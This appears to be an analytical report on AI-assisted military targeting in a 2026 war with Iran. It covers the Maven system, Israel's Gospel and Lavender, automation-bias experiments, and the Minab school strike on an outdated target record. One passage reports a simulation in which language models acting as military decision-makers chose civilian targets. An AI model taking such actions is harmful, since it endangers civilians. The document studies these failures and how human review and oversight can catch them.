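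In June 2026 the Pentagon partly credited a different model, Grok Gov, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled the opening strikes on 2,000 targets, and he called this a testament to the Grok Gov Model, according to *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026). He also said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 billion words, a day on the top-secret network. He did not explain how operators had used Grok in combat, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI* (Terrill, 2026).

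The declaration is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions until then and that it was unclear which other company's model would follow. Stanley was also supporting a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit against the power plant that runs xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Both models may have been in use. The public record doesn't show how either was used for any particular target.

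### The pace of the Iran campaign

The official counts are more reliable. On 2 March 2026 the Pentagon disclosed that US forces had struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (New Kerala, *US Reveals Epic Fury*). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. Comparing it with two earlier editions gives a rough estimate of how the pace changed.

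| Period | Total struck by the end of it | Average per day within it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | New Kerala |
| Days 2 to 13 | About 6,000 | 420 | CENTCOM |
| Days 14 to 29 | Over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Days 30 to 38 | Over 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That may be true, but on the first day the force could also use targets prepared in peacetime. The totals in the later rows are probably a better guide to how fast the force could find, approve and strike targets during the war, though they also depend on aircraft, munitions and how many worthwhile targets were left.

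Manson has put Maven's capacity much higher, writing for GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the language models and 5,000 with them. She did not say how much work "processing" a target involves. Over the 38 days, US forces struck about 340 targets a day, roughly a fifteenth of the higher figure. If the numbers are comparable, the commanders had plenty of candidate targets and could have set aside any building that nobody had looked at recently.

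If new pictures were available, they could probably have staffed the checks as well, since spending half an hour on each of 340 targets a day would take about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Hard cases would take much longer.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used recommendation software on a large scale in Gaza before the Iran war. One system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had once produced 100 in a day.

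Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and an analyst can check a recommendation by photographing the building, watching who goes in and looking up who owns it. Lavender identifies people as suspected members of armed groups, which is harder to check because membership isn't visible from the air. A drone can confirm that a man is at home, but to test whether he is a fighter, an analyst needs evidence that Lavender did not use to score him, such as an intercepted call or a captured list of names.

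In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate, and the army then authorised its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

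If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, since the army did not attack everybody on the list. The rate is also uncertain, because the people who checked the sample compared the system's output with other intelligence, which could be wrong too. A source told +972 that the training data had included some civil defence workers, so the system could mark someone who fitted its profile of a Hamas member but was not a fighter. The 20-second check tested only the person's sex, so it would have caught a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian.

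The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes its statement that information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The two sides disagree less about the software than about how people used it. A database that ranks suspects is making recommendations, rather than serving only as a tool for analysts, if officers strike based on the ranking without an analyst investigating each suspect.

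Later reporting supports the general picture. Chatham House cites The New York Times as reporting that Israel used AI to find targets for air strikes in Gaza, and the Brennan Center says media investigations found that analysts under immense pressure to approve AI-recommended targets did not corroborate them enough. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (November 2026), by a serving US Air Force officer, treats Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender as a settled fact. But the 10% and 20-second figures still come from +972's anonymous sources, and Israel hasn't released the data outsiders would need to recalculate them.

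### When allies share a platform

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. Five people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven in the war against Iran (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Washington Institute mentions a report that CENTCOM used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen.

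Militaries can use the same software without sharing data. Nobody has shown publicly that the American and Israeli versions exchanged target records, and NATO's version may hold quite different data from CENTCOM's.

The danger to independent checking depends on what else the allies share. Like the two Patriot batteries near Karbala, two allies with the same detection model can make the same mistake. The second ally's agreement adds no evidence if both run the model on the same picture. It adds some if they use separate pictures, but not much when both pictures contain the cause of the error, such as a type of lorry the model has never seen.

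Allies that use different models can still have the same wrong record, and CSIS describes a Maven feature that could make this more common. Machine-Assisted Disclosure tracks the rules on what foreigners may see and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. Allies would get useful warnings faster, but they would also get the warehouse's label faster, probably without the details that can't be released under the disclosure rules.

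The owners of a common platform could also make it support independent checks. It could show source descriptions and provenance tags beside each label, let a national team record its own opinion of a building before seeing anyone else's, and keep any disagreement on the target entry. These are ordinary software features, and they would cost little compared with the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon requested for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

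### What anyone has measured

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that human analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven's algorithms about 60%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article that repeats these figures, notes that the training data came mostly from deserts. The Brennan Center adds that the algorithms' accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

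These numbers are more than two years old, and computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but people still quote them as if they described the system in Iran. They are also ambiguous. "Correctly identifies a tank 60% of the time" could mean that the software misses 40 of every 100 tanks, or that 40 of every 100 things it calls tanks are something else, such as tractors. The second kind of error puts the wrong objects on target lists. An older assessment is clearer about this. When special operators tried Maven in Somalia from late 2017, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book. The operators at first found it useless and disconnected it, but it later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

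Newer public figures measure speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since then, which is very plausible. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it offers no error rates. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

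The search for smugglers at sea is one source of better evidence, because a crew can board a flagged vessel and check for drugs. A strike usually destroys the evidence that would show whether the label was right. An NGA official told Manson that Maven had helped detect, classify and stop more than three dozen suspect vessels, and Stanley recalled one that a crew then boarded. If the agency also counted the innocent boats that Maven flagged, it could calculate a proper error rate.

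Shabibi tried to measure results on the ground instead, and found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The study's title makes the stronger claim that harm increased. The number of US strikes that the algorithms assisted remains classified, so it is difficult to separate Maven's effect from that of other changes, such as looser rules for strikes in Somalia from 2017. The finding is better evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer than for the claim that it made them deadlier.

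For language models, the most relevant published test is Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). He had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) act as military decision-makers in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations set in three regions. He counted how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many civilian deaths they would accept. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90. On average, the models accepted 16.5 simulated civilian casualties per strike in early turns and 27.7 in late ones.

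These models are old by the standards of late 2026 and were used without the instructions and limits that a military system would have, so the rates probably don't carry over to Maven. But the gap between Llama and Gemini suggests that replacing one model with another, as the Pentagon did after it fell out with Anthropic, can change how a system treats civilians even if the surrounding software stays the same. Each replacement therefore needs its own test.

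Drinkall's experiment also scored the models against targets whose type was known. It measured which targets they selected for attack, so a model could score well while relying on a false record. An examiner could test for that by having the system classify 1,000 buildings as military or civilian, 50 of which have changed from military to civilian use since their last database entry. A system that simply repeated the database would score 95% while missing all 50 changes, so the published result should be how many of those 50 the system identified as civilian.

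The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of its operational testing office, which oversees much of the testing of AI-enabled weapons. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her that the software's errors could be controlled fairly well, and that this requires continual testing.

### The case for the software

Former commanders argue that these systems should be compared with earlier practice. Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Some of that information would have protected civilians. Software that searches every system at once is much more likely to find an analyst's stray remark about flour lorries. Maven also shows civilian populations, targets and friendly forces on one map, which older systems did not do.

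Software is also well suited to checking no-strike lists, because it can compare every nomination's coordinates with the list and repeat the check just before the strike, regardless of crew fatigue or an early departure for another mission. The officers who planned the 2015 operation in Kunduz never consulted the list. An automatic check of the building the gunship's sensor was pointing at would have immediately matched it to the hospital on the list. The same check would not have prevented the strike on the embassy in Belgrade, because the list had the embassy's old address.

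Delivering warnings faster could also save lives. The head of US Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. He was talking about threats to aircraft, but the same channel could carry a warning that the building below is a school, provided that somebody has recorded it as one and the link works.

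Defenders' other main argument is that people still make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, told the BBC that this is "the current set-up". There is no good public evidence that Maven launched a strike in Iran by itself. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. That distinction matters a great deal for responsibility but less for accuracy, because a person who approves the warehouse as a target based on the 2019 record makes the same mistake as a machine that does so.

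Much therefore depends on how commanders use the time they save. If Maven cuts half an hour from the work on a target folder, they can ask the analyst for another target or a second look at this one. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

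## How people review machine recommendations under time pressure

Each additional target still needs a person's approval, which is a strong safeguard only if that person checks the target against evidence the software did not supply. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to check.

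### Three ways to approve a wrong target

Suppose Maven recommends the warehouse as a target and an analyst has to approve or reject it. The analyst may approve it without checking it because the last forty recommendations were fine. This is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reports of 20-second reviews of Lavender's recommendations suggest something similar, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider those reports probably incorrect.

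A more careful analyst reads the whole folder, which contains a 2019 picture, truck detections and a summary by a language model. But the software chose these items because they relate to an ammunition store, and the remark about flour lorries is in another system, so reading the folder for an hour is hardly better than reading it for a minute. The analyst has to search outside the folder or ask for a new picture.

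An analyst may also assume that the software has checked the data. Because Maven cross-references military databases, an analyst might expect it to warn them if a record is seven years old. If the software has no such test, the lack of a warning does not show that the record is current. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because a machine gave no alert. This is why it matters what Central Command's staff expected of Maven before the strike on the school in Minab. Listing on the screen which tests the software has run could help.

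### A thousand targets and a hundred hours

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces struck on the first day against Iran, and 20 of them are based on incorrect records. These figures and the catch rates below are illustrative.

If analysts check every target with fresh evidence and catch 90% of 20 wrong records, they miss 2. If they only reread the record behind each proposal and catch 10%, perhaps because a date looks odd, they miss 18. Even if ten analysts read every record separately, each with an independent 10% chance of spotting an error, about 7 wrong records would remain (20 × 0.9¹⁰). In practice, the analysts would tend to overlook the same errors, so the number would probably be much higher.

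Checking targets against fresh evidence can also delay sound ones. If the new check casts doubt on 5% of the 980 sound targets, analysts will hold up 49 of them along with the 18 bad ones. Nearly three-quarters of the delays would then be unnecessary, and a commander in a hurry might well drop the check.

The pace of a campaign largely determines which check is possible. Ten analysts working ten hours each have 100 hours in total. The table assumes that 2% of the records on any list are wrong, a fresh check takes at least half an hour, and half of the wrong records are among the 200 oldest.

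| What the analysts do with 100 hours | Time per target checked | Wrong targets at the start | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all of 100 targets with fresh evidence | 1 hour | 2 | 0.2 |
| Reread the records of all 1,000 targets | 6 minutes | 20 | 18 |
| Check the 200 oldest records out of 1,000 with fresh evidence | 30 minutes | 20 | 11 |
| Limit the list to 200 targets and check all with fresh evidence | 30 minutes | 4 | 0.4 |

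Lengthening the target list from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of wrong strikes by 90, because there are ten times as many targets and the analysts no longer have time for the better check. If the commander insists on 1,000, the analysts do better spending all their time on the oldest records, leaving 800 targets unreviewed, than spending six minutes on each target. This assumes that new pictures are available, and collecting them takes aircraft or satellites as well as analysts.

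A reviewer in this example might stop checking, because approving all 1,000 targets unread would be right 98% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers could therefore find it harder to catch the remaining mistakes of a more accurate targeting system.

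### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received a suggestion attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

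People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people trust its advice more, though this reverses among those who know it best. People also switched about 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid a feature of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

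Switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on AI than about how much harm that reliance does.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online play the part of a drone operator, after reminding them that errors could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, though the researchers did not tell participants this. Participants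 answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. After they heard the robot's opinion, their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance made little difference, since a machine that gave its opinion in a text box still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time. When the robot happened to agree, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident. In a headquarters, that confidence could mislead the next person in the chain, who may take an analyst's certainty as a sign of good evidence.

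Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants could not look for more evidence, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. The results therefore show what people do when they can't verify a recommendation. An analyst who has a picture of a closed roof and no prospect of a new picture is in much the same position.

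Neither experiment isolates time pressure. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a Wharton study that apparently does. When an AI assistant was wrong, users followed it about three-quarters of the time, and a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a faulty answer instead of overriding it. If users accepted 75% of faulty answers without a limit (odds of 3 to 1), tripling the odds would raise that to 90% (9 to 1). The users were ordinary people who were not choosing targets.

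### Experiments with cadets

To test whether soldiers behave differently, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers used a model to estimate the chance of following it, which was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

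The researchers think training is a likely reason but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and they were already much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. Also, the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Still, the large gap suggests that civilian experiments overstate how often trained people follow bad advice they can easily check.

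The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and participants had nothing to change.

Cadets paid more attention than civilians to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life a tested system does deserve more trust. But in the experiment the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy, and the cadets had no way to find that out. An analyst who has heard that Maven's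 data are reliable has the same difficulty.

The more serious limit for targeting is that the researchers measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could see everything they needed. They left out the harder rounds because nobody could verify the answer by eye. Checking the warehouse from an old folder is more like those harder rounds. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as approving a building because no warning appeared. A cadet judging ten aircraft for a survey does not have the same fatigue or superiors as an analyst with 1,000 targets.

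In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then used a five-point scale to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimize total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

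The dilemma had no correct answer. No group went without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result suggests that people can still be swayed by an adviser after months of working with it, and that a reviewer's decision can depend on which recommendation came last.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with working military staff in three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* reports that the first took place in Las Vegas in April. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast without increasing mistakes.

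In the second trial, people and AI tools chose weapons for targets that had already been identified. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, and reviewers need more expertise to notice these than obvious mistakes. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley rates the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both accounts can be true, since people also make faulty plans.

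Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were 70% valid, though a correction would have raised the figure above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 plans would be faulty, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes. These errors may not matter much in planning, because a commander needs only one plan that works, but any wrong entry that reviewers miss on a target list can lead to a strike.

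The software did best in the third trial, in September. American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of them viable. The best AI tool scored 97%, and the systems took less than a minute, according to Henley (2026) in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stress, after about 20 pages of reading that many of them forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. Generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a finished plan, and none of the tools was ready for operations.

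The trial is good evidence that software can outperform tired people at combining many facts, which is a large part of military planning. But people had checked those facts in advance, so the trial could not show whether the software or the operators would notice a false one. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her reaction is reasonable for a first draft that somebody will improve, but it would be dangerous for a target list if reviewers paid less attention as their trust grew. Henley (2026) reports that the sprints have continued, and the organisers could easily test whether the software or the operators notice false targets by planting a few in the next one.

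### What makes a review better

Experience with AI seems to help. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey examined participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. About half of the relevant changes of answer were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. These groups may also have differed in other ways, so a training course would not necessarily have the same effect. Participants who got all five practice rounds right later switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Everyone received feedback, so this difference may reflect skill rather than the effect of feedback.

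Another common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This can't be enough, because participants in both civilian experiments did that and many still deferred to the machine. But the record shows where the reviewer and the software disagreed, and a headquarters could order a new picture of each of those targets before anyone changes an answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, which is encouraging, but that task is very different from targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues' account of the research, the most effective designs push people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

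A general warning to distrust machines would be a mistake, because people can also err by rejecting correct information. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, treats Petrov as the model for what people imagine a human in the loop to be. Reviewers have to be able to tell a false warning like the one Petrov received from a correct identification like the one the Vincennes crew rejected, and that usually takes evidence from a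 source other than the system in question.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that allies should also use the technology that speeds up targeting to strengthen oversight. Software could, for example, insert ten known false records among the 1,000, count how many the reviewers caught, and remove all ten before anyone assigned a weapon. The commander would have some reason to rely on the reviewers' approval if they caught nine, but could shorten the list to give them time to do better if they caught only one.

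## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and the US military's target database still listed it as an IRGC site. The strike is the closest real case to the warehouse in the port town, because the building's use had changed and nobody had updated the record.

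Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, ordered an investigation in March and reportedly chose an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The findings reached Central Command in April, but the Pentagon has not released them, although members of Congress demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, says that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff not to expect the findings before 3 November. A later newsletter, Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), cited legal scholars who wrote that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike. Most of what is publicly known about the American side therefore comes from unnamed officials,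 and the unreleased findings may contradict some of it.

### What happened in Minab

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Some pupils were the children of IRGC officers on the neighbouring base and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. When the staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 a.m. that schools were closing nationwide.

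Airwars (2026), the monitoring group, quotes an injured teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11.16 when a missile hit the school steps. A second missile hit the building less than a minute later. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour's notice or less.

The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. Just Security cites a video located by Bellingcat, an investigative group, that shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring IRGC base that day. Munitions experts thought photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the conflict known to use them. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

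President Trump said in the summer that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he didn't think the United States was responsible. The legal scholars cited by Banner and Backbone write that the government has not credibly shown that anyone else was.

The number of missiles is less certain. Bloomberg's fullest investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, reports that two Tomahawks struck the school and its grounds. Airwars records at least two missiles and notes that an Iranian education ministry spokesman described three attacks. Just Security also describes three. The Associated Press couldn't verify any number, but found from satellite images that munitions had hit at least five buildings in the compound, so some witnesses may have counted explosions on the base. Two hits on one building within a minute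 would make a stray missile unlikely. The school was probably an aim point, which fits later reports that the site was on the target list.

Reported death tolls also vary. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited state media reports that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In October, a group of US lawmakers gave a total of 175 in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

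| Source of the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it in March | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April, quoted by Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg in June, in the Los Angeles Times | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| US lawmakers, 8 October, published by the Office of Rep. Crow | 175 | 120 |
| Airwars, as quoted by the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 |

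The best-supported death toll is Airwars' minimum of 157, because its researchers identified each of those people by name. The prosecutor said his count of 156, which includes an unborn child, replaced an earlier total of 168 dead. The highest figures may come from someone mistaking 168 for the number of children and adding the teachers, though no source confirms this.

### How the record stayed wrong

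Commercial satellite images show the change of use. Builders seem to have finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Associated Press dates the fencing and conversion to more than a decade before the strike. By either estimate, the school had been separate from the base for at least eight years.

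People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. They said the tool had no link to the official target database and the information never reached commanders. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst saw that the building looked like a school and told one other person. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. The three reports agree, but they rely on unnamed sources and the news organisations may have spoken to some of the same officials, so the reports may not be independent.

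The Los Angeles Times reported that one or more people reviewed the same building several times in the following years, but none of them updated the database. No public account explains what these reviewers looked at. They may have seen only an old picture, or they may have studied the whole compound and paid little attention to one corner of it. Someone may also have noticed the school and assumed that a colleague would correct the entry.

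According to an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, specialists normally designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with layers of oversight, and nobody necessarily reviews it again until a strike is being considered. In a crisis, thousands of old entries can therefore need review in the same few weeks.

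Accounts of how old the information was are hard to reconcile. The New York Times found that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that this imagery did not show the school. But imagery from 2019 should have shown the walls and probably the football pitch. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including data on the IRGC site, was more than ten years old, so it may predate the walls.

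The label may have been older than the image, in which case an analyst could have found the school by carefully examining an image the military already had. If the image itself was more than ten years old, finding the school would have required a newer one. The investigators presumably know which was the case, and publishing the image's date would largely resolve the question.

### The rush before the war

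In late February the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and that the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System under its old label, and the system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Central Command officers then created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings.

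In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, the Los Angeles Times reports. Staff could have used the time saved to review old records, but the officials said that the order for a huge opening assault compressed the time for finalising targets.

CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts prompting users to verify old information again (summarised in Aydogan, 2026). Senior commanders reportedly set the alerts aside, and two sources told CNN they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation.

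Analysts had reportedly updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites like the one in Minab until later. This order made sense in the final days, since a missile launcher can move overnight and attack a ship the next morning. But staff could have checked the fixed sites well before the rush began, because a picture of the school taken in January would still have been accurate at the end of February.

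Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why. This does not fit easily with the report about alerts, because commanders who dismissed a warning must have known that the data was old, while staff who trusted Maven to warn them may not have known. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people. An analyst developing a target could have seen the alerts while a planner viewing the list in Maven did not, though CNN's account, as Aydogan summarises it, does not name the platform that displayed them.

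Better software may help if the planner saw no warning before the February strike, but if a commander saw one and ignored it, that commander could ignore the next one too.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon had also dismantled much of a separate safeguard. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian harm mitigation teams. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. According to the law professor Rebecca Crootof's 2026 Lawfare article, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the department hired about 166 people for this work.

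Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. These numbers come from unnamed people with direct knowledge, but several news organisations have reported them and the Pentagon does not seem to have disputed them. The lawmakers' letter says that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the department to set up, shrank from more than 30 people to seven.

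Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory.

It is uncertain whether a full team would have found the school. If each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day had needed half an hour's review, ten people could have finished the 500 hours of work in little more than a week, while one person would have needed about three months. At that rate, the old team could have reviewed every target if somebody had invited it early enough. Its members would also have looked for schools, since that is part of mapping civilian surroundings. But if they had worked from the same database entry, they could have planned around the houses outside the compound and accepted the school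 as part of the base.

The cuts also stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists, Wes Bryant told the Associated Press. Bryant, who joined the centre in 2024 and led a branch there, has become a critic of the department. He said it was well known during his time there that the lists were out of date. They were therefore already a weak safeguard before Hegseth arrived. No public account says whether the school was on a list.

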